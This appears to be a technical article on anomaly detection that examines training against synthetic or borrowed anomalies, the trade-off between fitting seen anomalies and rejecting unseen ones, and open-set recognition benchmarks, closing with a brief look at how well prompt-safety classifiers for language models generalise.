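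None of these tests contained a real attack. The risk measure treats noise as the anomalies, which favours a method trained against the same noise, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM. The measure also becomes imprecise when the normal region is small. Their plot for the traffic data covers regions from a hundredth down to a millionth of the space. With 100,000 noise points in the test set, a region covering a millionth of the space would contain only 0.1 points on average, so the test could hardly distinguish it from a region half its size.

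Steinwart and colleagues also warn that their justification covers only points drawn from the chosen $\mu$, with matching weights, and that other sampling plans may perform badly. The distribution $\mu$ does not have to be uniform. Together with $\rho$ it defines what counts as an anomaly, and they consider the freedom to choose it important for categorical data. In NSL-KDD, for example, a real connection has a 1 in one of its protocol columns and 0 in the others, while a uniform point has fractions in all of them. A network could reject every uniform point by looking for fractions in these columns, where no real attack has them.

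### Mixing known anomalies with noise

Uniform noise alone ignores the attacks the operator already knows. Lau, Zhou and colleagues therefore train against a mixture. If $q$ is the density of seen anomalies and a share $t$ of the anomaly class is synthetic, the classifier compares normal data with

$$\mu(x)=(1-t)\,q(x)+t\,v$$

where $v$ is the constant density of the uniform points. With $n$ normal examples $x_i$, $m$ seen anomalies $a_j$ and $k$ synthetic anomalies $z_l$, the training loss has three parts:

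$$\frac{s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),1\big)+\frac{(1-s)(1-t)}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(a_j),-1\big)+\frac{(1-s)\,t}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\ell\big(f(z_l),-1\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is the hinge loss. Setting $t = 1$ gives training against noise alone, and $t = 0$ gives ordinary two-class training.

In the running example, with normal data centred at 0 and seen anomalies at 4, a two-class classifier trained with equal weights accepts everything below 2, including the intruder at −6. The table shows how training with uniform points from −10 to 10 changes this.

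| Uniform share of the anomaly class | Accepted values | Normal data rejected | Seen anomalies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.001 | −4.24 to 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | −2.96 to 2.00 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | −2.35 to 2.01 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 | −2.04 to 2.04 | 4.2% | 2.5% |

Even a noise share of one in a thousand is enough for the classifier to reject −6. The density of seen anomalies there is about $10^{-22}$, and the density of normal data is also tiny, so almost any fixed amount of noise exceeds both. Near 2, the noise is small compared with both known classes, so the boundary between them hardly moves.

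The table describes the ideal classifier. In a real training set with 1,000 anomalies, a share of 0.001 is a single random point, so the network's output at −6 depends largely on where that point falls.

The noise also has to cover every value that an input could plausibly take. The uniform density is zero below −10, so at −12 the ideal classifier goes back to comparing the two known classes and accepts the input. A trained network might still reject it, but the objective doesn't require that.

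Adding uniform noise to the anomaly class can leave a classifier that accepts few seen anomalies but ranks them less well against normal inputs. Under ordinary training, a normal input at −3 looks far less suspicious than a seen anomaly at 2.5. When half the anomaly class is uniform noise, the ratio $p/\mu$ is 0.18 at −3 and 0.20 at 2.5, so the order is reversed. The ratio $p/q$ gives the best possible ranking of seen anomalies against normal data, and a classifier also trained on noise has to depart from it.

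### Removing the jump

Synthetic anomalies also fix the problem that Lau, Zhou and colleagues found where two classes touch. The expected label jumps from −1 to 1 there, and no continuous network can approximate the jump closely. Once the anomaly class contains noise, $\mu$ replaces $q$ in the formula for the expected label $f_P$, and the denominator, $s\,p(x)+(1-s)\,\mu(x)$, never falls below $(1-s)\,t\,v$. If $p$ and $q$ are continuous within the range of the noise, $f_P$ is too.

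In the earlier example, two triangular densities meet at 0.5, with normal data on the right. If half the anomaly class is instead uniform between 0 and 1, the expected label is −1 at the border and rises smoothly, passing zero at 0.531. Normal inputs between 0.5 and 0.531 then fall on the anomalous side, as do those in a strip of the same width just below 1. Together they make up 1.6% of normal data. The original classes were perfectly separable, so the noise introduces a few unavoidable errors, but it also gives the network a target it can approximate everywhere.

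### What the convergence rate costs

With a continuous target, Lau, Zhou and colleagues can prove that the error of a ReLU network trained this way approaches that of the best classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the smoothness of $f_P$, where $\alpha=1$ means roughly that it changes at a limited rate, and larger values mean that its slopes change gradually too. If all three samples grow in proportion to $N$, the limit on the excess error shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, like

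$$N^{-\frac{\alpha(r+1)}{d+\alpha(r+2)}}$$

They describe the rate as optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one using these assumptions alone. The rate is still extremely slow in high dimensions. With $\alpha=1$ and $r=1$ the exponent is $2/(d+3)$, so halving the limit takes $2^{(d+3)/2}$ times as much data.

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times as much |
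| 21 (Thyroid) | 4,096 times |
| 100 | $3\times10^{15}$ times |
| 1,024 (MVTec) | $4\times10^{154}$ times |

Smoothness can make up for high dimension. If the smoothness $\alpha$ equals the dimension $d$, halving the limit takes four times the data, whatever $d$ is. It is hard to know whether the expected label for network traffic is close to that smooth, and it seems doubtful with categorical columns.

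A second limitation is that the theorem bounds the error on the training mixture, in which synthetic anomalies are scattered evenly, and not the error on a particular new anomaly. Suppose the classifier in the running example wrongly accepts an interval of width 0.1 around −6. If half the anomaly class is uniform, this adds only 0.125 percentage points to the error, but the detector would miss every instance of a new attack that always produces values inside that interval.

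### Turning the dial on NSL-KDD

For data with many columns, the experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. On NSL-KDD, Lau, Zhou and colleagues varied only the number of uniform points in the training data. The attack seen in training is again privilege escalation.

| Uniform points | AUPR on denial of service (unseen) | AUPR on privilege escalation (seen) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.345 | 0.609 |
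| as many as real examples | 0.793 | 0.486 |
| 20 times as many | 0.763 | 0.298 |
| *random ranking* | *0.431* | *0.007* |

Going from no synthetic points to an equal number raises the network's score on denial of service from below random to nearly twice the random value, but lowers its score on the attack it was trained to recognise by about a fifth. Up to that point, the operator can trade detection of seen anomalies for detection of unseen ones by adding synthetic points. Adding more than that lowers both scores.

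The network gets most of its gain on denial of service from only about 70 uniform points, one per thousand real examples. The standard NSL-KDD training file has only 52 examples of privilege escalation, the seen attack, so 70 random points already make up more than half the anomaly class. With as many uniform points as real examples, they outnumber the seen attacks by more than a thousand to one. In the running example, going from none to 70 is like moving from the top row of the table to somewhere below the row for 0.5.

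This imbalance may also explain the losses. If every training point counts equally, the 52 real attacks have almost no influence on a network trained against more than a million random points. The three-part loss could avoid this, because it fixes the weight of each part regardless of how many points it contains. More random points would then only make the third average more accurate. An operator who cares about known attacks would do better to choose $t$ directly than to let the sample sizes determine it.

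Lau, Zhou and colleagues report that synthetic anomalies improved results on 19 of 24 unseen kinds of anomaly across their datasets. If the synthetic anomalies made no difference and each result were a fair coin toss, 19 or more improvements would occur about once in 300 tries. But the kinds are not independent, since the three unseen attacks in NSL-KDD share one trained network and the MVTec objects share one set of features. The method did not help on the other five kinds, and a developer cannot tell beforehand which kinds those will be. Each experiment was run only three times, so small differences in either direction mean little.

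### Why noise helps at all in 1,024 dimensions

MVTec is the puzzling case because each photograph becomes 1,024 numbers, and random points in a space with that many dimensions are far from the normal data. Suppose again that each number in a normal input is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and that the noise is uniform between −10 and 10 in each dimension. Normal inputs are then about 32 units from the centre, and noise points are about 185 units away.

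With equal weights, the best classifier accepts a ball with a radius of 65, which is twice as wide as the data, although the same method gave a tight interval in one dimension. The ball includes nearly every anomaly that is shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in all 1,024 numbers. These anomalies are very easy to distinguish from normal inputs, since they lie about 58 units from the centre of the normal data, compared with 32 for normal inputs. To get the level set that holds 95% of normal data, the developer would have to set $\rho$ to about $10^{685}$. No training run can use a weight that large, and no realistic sample would contain even one uniform point close enough to the boundary to show where the boundary should be.

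So a network cannot learn the shape of the normal region from uniform points here. It can only learn about the distant space, which may be enough to fix a coarse mistake. An ordinary two-class network may accept something like a half-space. If the boundary passes near the normal data, about half of the uniform points fall on the accepted side, all labelled anomalous. Training has to bend or move the boundary to reject them, and the new boundary may also reject real anomalies that were far inside the accepted side.

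Distant points also influence training out of proportion to their number. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input, so a point 185 units out produces a gradient about six times as large as a normal input does, other things being equal. This could partly explain why a small amount of noise has such a large effect.

However, fitting the noise does not require a closed region. In 1,024 dimensions, a single half-space can reject 300 random uniform points while its boundary stays more than four standard deviations from the centre of the normal data. MVTec has 200 to 400 training examples per object, so with an equal number of uniform points the network could classify every training point correctly and still accept an unbounded region. The training objective does not favour a closed region over an unbounded one, so the result depends on the network and how it is trained.

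The improvement is more likely because the features of real photographs have far fewer than 1,024 effective dimensions, and other defects move these features in directions that the seen defect did not cover. Noise would then discourage the network from relying on a single direction. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the network recovers a level set, and it would explain why the gains are common but unreliable.

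### Putting the noise closer to the data

Negative sampling, which John Sipple proposed in 2020 for detecting failing devices, is the plain form of training against uniform noise. It uses observed data as positive examples and random points as negative ones. With more dimensions, a smaller share of the random points lands among normal data. In the one-dimensional example, the share was a fifth. With ten independent numbers on the same range, only about one in two million lands in the region that holds 95% of normal data. The "anomalous" labels are then almost always right, but they are much less informative because the two classes have become too easy to tell apart.

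DROCC, from *Deep Robust One-Class Classification* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), looks for difficult points instead. For each normal example $x_i$, it searches a surrounding shell for the point that the current network finds most normal, and trains the network to reject it:

$$\ell\big(f(x_i),1\big)+\eta\max_{r_1\,\le\,\lVert z-x_i\rVert\,\le\,r_2}\ \ell\big(f(z),-1\big)$$

The search resembles ACET's, but it starts from normal data instead of noise images, so its synthetic anomalies are close enough to the normal data to shape the boundary. It needs no labelled anomalies and no noise samples far from the normal data.

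The difficulty is now choosing the inner radius $r_1$. Too large a radius leaves a loose boundary, and too small a radius labels normal inputs as anomalous. In 1,024 independent dimensions there may be no good value, because two random normal inputs are about 45 units apart. A shell that starts 20 units from a training example would contain points closer to that example than nearly any new normal input will be. DROCC avoids this problem to the extent that normal data lie on a low-dimensional surface, as it assumes. On such a surface, new normal inputs are close to old ones, and a step of length $r_1$ usually leads off the surface.

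### Borrowing anomalies from other data

The synthetic points can also be real data from somewhere else. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) call this *Outlier Exposure*. They trained an image classifier on its usual classes and added a large collection of unrelated photographs, on which the network had to give every class the same probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{CE}(y,f(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

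Here $x'$ is a borrowed photograph and $K$ is the number of classes. The penalty has much the same aim as CEDA's but uses photographs instead of noise. The false alarm rate at 95% recall, averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images, fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for those trained on CIFAR-100. In these experiments, simple noise did not work as well as real images, because a network can learn to reject noise without learning anything about unfamiliar photographs. This fits ACET's failure to lower confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs.

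The framework of Steinwart and colleagues helps explain why photographs are better. With borrowed images as $\mu$, the classifier accepts an input when it is more typical of normal data than of photographs in general. Features shared by normal data and photographs cancel out of the density ratio.

The example from Reiss and colleagues shows this. Only one of its 1,024 numbers is informative, and a detector that knew the exact density of normal data caught 10% of anomalies four standard deviations away, at a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose the borrowed data vary five times as widely as normal data in the informative number and have the same distribution in the others. The densities of the other 1,023 numbers then cancel, so $p/\mu$ depends only on the informative number. At the same false alarm rate, the ideal classifier catches 98% of those anomalies, regardless of the dimension.

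Because of the same cancellation, the classifier ignores any feature in which the borrowed data match normal data, so it will accept an anomaly that is unusual only in that feature. Borrowed data bring back a version of the original problem, because the network learns to reject data that differ from normal data in the same ways as the borrowed examples.

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) treated one class of ImageNet photographs as normal and trained an ordinary two-class network to separate it from random natural images. With just 64 random images, the network beat the best deep anomaly detectors of the time. Ruff and colleagues attribute this to images carrying information at many scales at once, which makes each example anomaly unusually informative.

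The test was favourable because its anomalies, like most random natural images, were photographs of other kinds of object. In the terms used earlier, the density of the unseen anomalies was not much greater than a constant times that of the borrowed ones, which is the condition under which two-class training generalises. Borrowed images are less suited to detecting a hairline crack in a pill, because a picture of a dog differs so obviously from a good pill that a network can reject it without learning anything about the pill's surface.

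Researchers have used image generators to produce defects like that. In *Unseen Visual Anomaly Generation*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to add damage, described in text, to a photograph of a normal object, and report that training on the results improves detection. The generated defects stay close to the normal data, as DROCC's points do, and look like plausible photographs, as borrowed images do. But a person or another model has to describe each defect first, so the training set still lacks any damage that was not described and that leaves different traces from the damage that was.

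## Does a closer fit cost rejection?

Lau, Seck and colleagues compared half-spaces, equality separators and RBF units on four anomaly detection tasks and saw a trade-off between reaching a low training loss and rejecting unseen anomalies. They argue that units that are more local reject better but are harder to train, and that equality separators balance the two. But among otherwise similar classifiers in their results, those that detect the seen anomaly best are mostly better at detecting unseen ones too, which is the opposite of what this trade-off implies.

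### A ring of normal points

In the smallest task, each input is a point with two coordinates. Normal points lie on a circle of radius 1, seen anomalies on a circle of radius 2 and unseen anomalies on a circle of radius 0.5, all with the same centre. The training and test sets had 100 points each, three quarters of them normal. The networks had two hidden layers of five units. The researchers varied the type of unit in the hidden layers and in the output layer, and trained every combination 20 times from different starting weights. The table gives the average AUPR for telling normal points from unseen anomalies.

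| Output unit | ReLU-type hidden units | Bump hidden units | RBF hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Equality separator | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| RBF | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A random ranking scores 0.75, which suggests that normal points are the class to find in this test. Local units improved the score. With ReLU-type hidden units, changing the output unit from a half-space to an RBF, which is local, raised the average from below random to 0.97.

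Locality doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because three classifiers with the same local kernel (RBF) scored at opposite extremes. An equality separator scored a perfect 1.00, while an SVM and logistic regression both scored 0.54. That is the lowest possible score with this mix of points, and a classifier gets it by ranking every anomaly as more normal than every normal point. Presumably the "normal" scores from the SVM and logistic regression kept rising with distance from the outer ring, and the unseen anomalies are farther from that ring than the normal points are.

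The task also doesn't test whether a classifier can enclose the normal data. A disc of radius 1.5 is closed and excludes every seen anomaly, but accepts every unseen one because they lie inside the ring. To succeed, a classifier has to leave a hole in the middle.

Adding a third hidden layer is the only change on this task that might show that a closer fit makes rejection worse, since Lau, Seck and colleagues concluded that the deeper networks had overfitted to the seen anomalies. The evidence for overfitting is weak, because although the average for half-space outputs on RBF hidden units fell from 0.83 to 0.63, none of the other eight averages fell by more than 0.04, and one rose by 0.07.

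In a simpler test without unseen anomalies, a single equality separator, which puts one class in a strip, separated two overlapping clusters of points as well as a linear SVM, which puts it in a half-space. Their scores matched to two decimal places at all seven noise levels in the main comparison.

### Fitting denial of service

On NSL-KDD, denial of service was the seen attack. The table gives the AUPR for each attack. The last row is for an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values until each point is alone. Anomalies usually need fewer splits.

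| Classifier | Denial of service (seen) | Probe | Privilege escalation | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 |
| Half-space network | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.016 | 0.180 |
| Equality separator network | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 |
| RBF network | 0.356 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.228 |
| SVM, linear kernel | 0.876 | 0.494 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| SVM, RBF kernel | 0.959 | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.524 |
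| One-class SVM, RBF kernel | 0.779 | 0.827 | 0.405 | 0.760 |
| Isolation forest, normal data only | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.039 | 0.438 |

The equality separators beat the half-spaces on both denial of service and remote access, so the results don't show a consistent trade-off between fit and rejection. The half-space network and the one-class SVM, compared alone, do suggest one, since the network is much better on denial of service and much worse on remote access. The RBF network did worse than random on denial of service and barely better than random on the other attacks, so its looser fit did not improve rejection. Replacing the SVM's linear kernel with a local one raised its score on all four attacks.

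The two SVMs with an RBF kernel do show a trade-off. The one-class version scored 0.18 lower on denial of service and 0.24 higher on remote access, and its score on privilege escalation was about eleven times as high. Since both use the same type of kernel, the difference probably comes from the training objective, although the kernel widths may have differed.

The one-class SVM in the table was also at a disadvantage because its training data included the denial-of-service attacks, which make up about 40% of the normal and denial-of-service records combined in the standard training file. When the researchers trained it on normal traffic alone, its score on denial of service rose to 0.835 and its score on remote access fell only slightly, to 0.745.

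The isolation forest ignores the labels and never encountered denial of service in training, yet it detected that attack better than the half-space network, which was trained on it. The forest also detected the other three attacks better than that network did.

### Nine networks compared

The researchers also trained each type of network with Deep SAD and with negative sampling, using ten random points for each training example. Each cell gives the AUPR on denial of service, then on remote access.

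| Training | Half-spaces | Equality separators | RBF units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class | 0.944, 0.180 | 0.974, 0.510 | 0.356, 0.228 |
| Negative sampling | 0.936, 0.139 | 0.945, 0.206 | 0.350, 0.223 |
| Deep SAD | 0.955, 0.447 | 0.960, 0.509 | 0.935, 0.142 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite). If a closer fit reduced rejection, the correlation between the two scores would be negative. It is 0.58 across all nine networks, and 0.96 without the two RBF networks that failed to learn even the seen attack. For the remaining seven networks, the correlation of denial of service with privilege escalation is 0.75, and with probes 0.57. These results show no sign of a trade-off, though seven networks trained on the same data are a small sample.

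Negative sampling lowered the scores of the half-space and equality separator networks on all four attacks. In the later experiment by Lau, Zhou and colleagues, however, random points greatly improved detection of denial of service as an unseen attack. In the earlier experiment, denial of service was the seen attack, and the random points far outnumbered the real examples.

### Scores from identical outputs

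The one-vs-set machine, an SVM with a second parallel hyperplane, shows the largest trade-off in the results. It scored 0.717 on denial of service, far below the ordinary SVM, but 0.610 on remote access and 0.503 on privilege escalation, the highest score of any method on that attack. Lau, Seck and colleagues suggest that some normal data and these unseen attacks lie where the SVM is most confident.

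There is a simpler explanation. Suppose a classifier gives the same output to every input. Its precision-recall curve then has only two points. Precision is 1 at a recall of 0, by convention, and equals the share of anomalies, $\pi$, at a recall of 1. The area under the straight line between them is

$$\frac{1+\pi}{2}$$

With the shares of anomalies in the NSL-KDD test, this gives 0.718 for denial of service, 0.600 for probes, 0.504 for privilege escalation and 0.610 for remote access. The machine scored 0.717, 0.600, 0.503 and 0.610, which match to within rounding, so it almost certainly gave every connection the same answer and detected nothing. The researchers warn that AUPR may not suit a method that only outputs yes or no. Average precision, computed with the formula given earlier, would have been $\pi$, the same as for a random ranking.

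The same calculation explains the RBF classifiers' results on MVTec. The researchers trained a single output unit of each type on the DINOv2 features, with no hidden layer. The last column gives the score a classifier would get by giving every object the same output, calculated from the numbers of good objects and unseen defects in each test set. The capsule test set has 23 good objects and 86 unseen defects.

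| Object | Half-space | Equality separator | RBF unit | Identical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Hazelnut | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Leather | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| Pill | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Wood | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Zipper | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.879 |

The last two columns agree to three decimal places for all six objects. Training AUPR below 0.55 also fits this explanation, because defects made up less than a tenth of each training set, so identical outputs would score between 0.50 and 0.55. The RBF units had learned nothing, so their results on MVTec can't show how well a trained local classifier rejects unseen anomalies.

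The half-spaces and equality separators both scored well on the training data, and their average scores on unseen defects differed by at most 0.03. When the researchers scored six kinds of pill defect separately, the equality separator did better on all six. Its biggest lead was on faulty imprints, 0.573 against 0.470, but its score there had a standard deviation of 0.094 between runs.

### Why the RBF networks failed

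Lau, Seck and colleagues report that the loss of RBF networks on NSL-KDD often settled a few orders of magnitude above that of the other networks. They suspect that training stopped at a very poor solution.

Their settings made this likely. They fixed the width of every RBF unit and trained only its centre, so that each type of unit would have the same number of parameters. As calculated earlier, if a unit is too narrow for the number of dimensions, its output and gradient are both practically zero for every input.

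The researchers did more to help the strip networks train than the RBF networks. For Thyroid, they widened the strip units' bump to make training less sensitive to the starting weights, and they tried three widths. They also applied batch normalisation before the activation in the half-space and strip networks, which kept inputs near the responsive part of the unit, but in the RBF networks they could only apply it afterwards. To test locality fairly, they would have needed to choose the width of the RBF networks' balls with the same care.

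The Deep SAD results show that RBF units, which are local, can fit NSL-KDD. With pretraining and an extra layer, their score on denial of service, the seen attack, rose from 0.356 to 0.935. But on remote access, an unseen attack, they scored only 0.142, worse than random and worse than the other two types of unit trained the same way.

Thyroid has only 21 numbers per patient. Hyperfunction was the seen anomaly and subnormal function the unseen one.

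| Classifier | Hyperfunction (seen) | Subnormal function (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.889 | 0.340 |
| Half-space network | 0.907 | 0.459 |
| Equality separator network | 0.934 | 0.596 |
| RBF network | 0.030 | 0.082 |

Each improvement on the seen anomaly comes with a larger improvement on the unseen one. The RBF network scored 0.103 on both anomalies together. *Supplementary Material for ADBench* lists a thyroid dataset that appears to draw on the same patients, and 7.4% of that dataset is anomalies, so a score of 0.103 is probably little better than random.

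The ability to enclose a region, which the closing number measures, doesn't explain the equality separators' lead either. The networks had too few hidden units on NSL-KDD (60 for 119 inputs) for strips or half-spaces to enclose a region, but enough on Thyroid (200 for 21 inputs) for both to do so. Yet the lead over half-spaces was 0.33 on NSL-KDD's remote access attacks and only 0.14 on Thyroid's subnormal function class. On MVTec, a single strip, which cannot enclose a region in 1,024 dimensions, still did slightly better than a half-space on most objects. A more likely reason for the lead is that a strip also rejects inputs on the side opposite the seen anomalies, though no experiment tested this directly.

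### Seeds, settings and the seen attack

The researchers repeated the NSL-KDD experiments three or five times. The equality separators' score on remote access varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.113), but their lead over half-spaces was about three times that. On probes, their average was slightly lower than that of half-spaces and varied just as much, so neither type was clearly better.

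The main comparison also mixes two loss functions, logistic loss for half-spaces and squared error for equality separators. This makes little difference, because equality separators score higher on remote access with either loss. With logistic loss for both, half-spaces score 0.180 and equality separators 0.446. With squared error for both, the scores are 0.133 and 0.510. The researchers tried four network sizes but give results for only one, which they chose partly because the networks overfitted easily, so it is unknown whether the lead is as large at the other sizes.

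They tried only denial of service as the seen attack. Lau, Zhou and colleagues later trained an ordinary network on privilege escalation, and it did slightly better on remote access than the equality separators did here. The two papers' networks also differ in other ways, but the choice of seen attack may matter as much as the choice of unit.

The clothing experiments by Ye and colleagues, described earlier, provide independent support for this. Training their detector on labelled shirts made it miss most boots, but training it on labelled sneakers did not. Learning a seen anomaly can therefore make a detector worse at rejecting unseen ones, depending on which anomaly it learns.

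### Accuracy on known classes

Research on open-set recognition provides much more evidence on fit and rejection. In this task, a classifier learns several known classes, such as six of the ten digits, and must also recognise when an image belongs to none of them. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether classifiers that are more accurate on the known classes are also better at rejecting images from other classes.

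For three methods trained on the field's standard small datasets, which include digits, house numbers and small photographs, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95. Much of this may reflect the datasets, since digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unfamiliar digits. For networks of many designs tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 known classes, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Within ResNets, one family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

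Their most persuasive result comes from improving the training of the standard method, which rejects an image when the highest class probability is low. With longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and other standard improvements, its AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827 on TinyImageNet and from 0.677 to 0.901 on CIFAR-10. The lower figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may account for part of the gain. The improved method was competitive with much more elaborate ones.

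Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it is correct on a fraction $p$ of the inputs to which it gives confidence $p$. A classifier that minimises cross-entropy loss on unlimited data is calibrated, and more accurate classifiers should come closer to calibration. Low confidence would then be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. But calibration only covers inputs drawn from the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can still be certain about an unknown object, as the results on ReLU networks show.

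Part of the link may come from false alarms instead. Known images that the classifier gets wrong often have low confidence, so they look like unknown ones. Suppose that unknown images are indistinguishable from misclassified known images, but that the AUROC for telling them from correctly classified ones is 0.95. At 60% accuracy the overall AUROC is

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

and at 90% accuracy it is 0.905. The classifier treats unknown images exactly as before, but rejects fewer known ones by mistake.

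### How this differs from learning a seen anomaly

In open-set recognition, every known class counts as normal data, and the training set contains no anomalies. Accuracy there measures how well the classifier tells these classes apart. In anomaly detection with labels, fit also includes how well the classifier separates normal data from the seen anomaly.

The number of classes affects how many features a network has to learn. Telling 1,000 kinds of object apart requires many features, and an unfamiliar object is likely to look unusual in some of them. A network may need very few to separate normal traffic from denial of service, and could do it well without using the number of failed logins.

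The rejection rules also differ. An open-set classifier can reject an image that slightly resembles several known classes but closely resembles none, whereas a two-class detector rejects only what falls on the anomalous side of its boundary. The intruder at −6 in the running example lies deep on the normal side, and separating the two known classes more accurately does not require the network to move it to the other side.

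Because of these differences, we can't use the correlation in open-set recognition to predict what happens when a detector fits one seen anomaly more closely. But the correlation does contradict the general claim that fitting the training data better makes a classifier worse at rejecting unknown inputs.

### Where the correlation weakens

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, re-examined the correlation using networks that differed less from each other. They applied 21 detection methods to 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. The unfamiliar test images came from eight datasets, ranging from objects similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits.

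Among networks with accuracy up to that of the original ResNet-50, 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.08 among networks above 76.2% and 0.04 across all networks. Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, so the positive correlation up to 76.2% largely reflects a comparison between these and ordinary networks. Above 76.2%, the decline in AUROC was very small on average, but it was pronounced for two methods that alter a network's internal activations and absent for one that uses only its output probabilities.

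Krumpl and colleagues' result seems to contradict the near-perfect correlation between accuracy and rejection that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets. But those ResNets differed in size, while Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training. Higher accuracy may therefore go with better rejection when it comes from a larger network, but not when it comes from a new training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues found that some recipes, such as blending pairs of training images, squeeze the features into a smaller space and make the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found a negative correlation in large-scale tests.

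Rejection can also change while fit stays the same. Sharma and Mourya trained each network once, then compared up to eleven ways of scoring its features. The choice of score strongly affected how well each network rejected unknown classes.

Two studies of brain signals found results closer to the original claim. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) trained classifiers on recordings of people imagining three kinds of movement, then tested whether they rejected unfamiliar ones. Classifiers that were more accurate on the known movements were also better at rejecting the unfamiliar ones, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 for two methods that average many predictions. But the median AUROC for these methods was only 0.54 and 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

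*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) held out each of four seizure types in turn. Accuracy on the remaining three was between 0.55 and 0.74. On seizures of unknown type, the better of two scores reached an AUROC of 0.64. The paper attributes this result partly to the classifier's moderate accuracy, which is plausible, but it doesn't compare the classifier with a more accurate one.

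A classifier with good features can still make many confident mistakes. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a linear classifier that used DINOv2 features on photographs of birds. The classifier accepted 16.3% of all birds from unknown species, and 44.2% of the unknown birds to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. The second rate is necessarily higher because the classifier accepts images based on confidence. If the threshold for acceptance was above 0.9, the two rates imply that about 37% of unknown birds received a confidence of at least 0.9. The paper concludes that better features alone do not solve the problem when an unknown class closely resembles a known one.

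### Benchmarks that mix the kinds of anomaly

Large comparisons of anomaly detectors are less informative on this question than their size suggests. ADBench covers 30 algorithms: 14 that use no labels, seven that use a few and nine ordinary supervised classifiers. For datasets such as Fashion-MNIST, it treats one class as normal and all the others as anomalies. If the labelled anomalies are a random sample from those other classes, they will usually include most of the kinds in the test set. A high score could then come entirely from recognising kinds of anomaly seen in training.

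*Supplementary Material for ADBench* cites earlier arguments that a method must build on unsupervised learning to detect both known and unknown anomalies. The NSL-KDD results partly support this. The one-class SVM did best on remote access and much better than any trained network on privilege escalation. But the isolation forest, which also uses no labels, did worse on remote access than the two-class SVM with an RBF kernel. To settle this, a benchmark would have to train on one kind of anomaly at a time and score every other kind separately, as Ye and colleagues did.

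### Harmful prompts for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they screen prompts for harmful requests. They train a classifier on examples of safe and unsafe prompts, and users later ask about harms the examples did not cover.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents such a classifier in three sizes. The classifier labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that support the decision. The table gives its scores, out of 100, after training on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset. The other two test sets come from different collections of prompts.

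| Size of classifier (parameters) | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 84.2 | 69.7 | 56.6 |
| 86 million | 86.6 | 75.6 | 67.6 |
| 304 million | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |

Larger versions of the classifier did better on prompts like those in training and improved even more on the other collections. When Islam and Surdeanu trained on WildGuardMix instead, larger versions did better on that dataset and on ToxicChat, but scores on AEGIS 2.0 stayed almost the same. ResNets of different sizes show a similar pattern. However, the collections share many kinds of harm, so the test mainly measures how well the classifier handles different wording and labelling rules.

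*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark based on the safety policies of online platforms, found that existing classifiers detect violations much better in some risk categories than in others. It suggests that some risks are underrepresented in the classifiers' development. It did not control what the classifiers had seen in training, so a low score could also mean that a category is hard to judge.

A more direct test would leave one topic out of training and then score the classifier on that topic alone. Harmful prompts on different topics may share features, such as asking for help to hurt someone or avoid getting caught, so a classifier might already reject many prompts on a new topic. But a developer who has no examples of a new harm cannot tell in advance whether the classifier will reject it.
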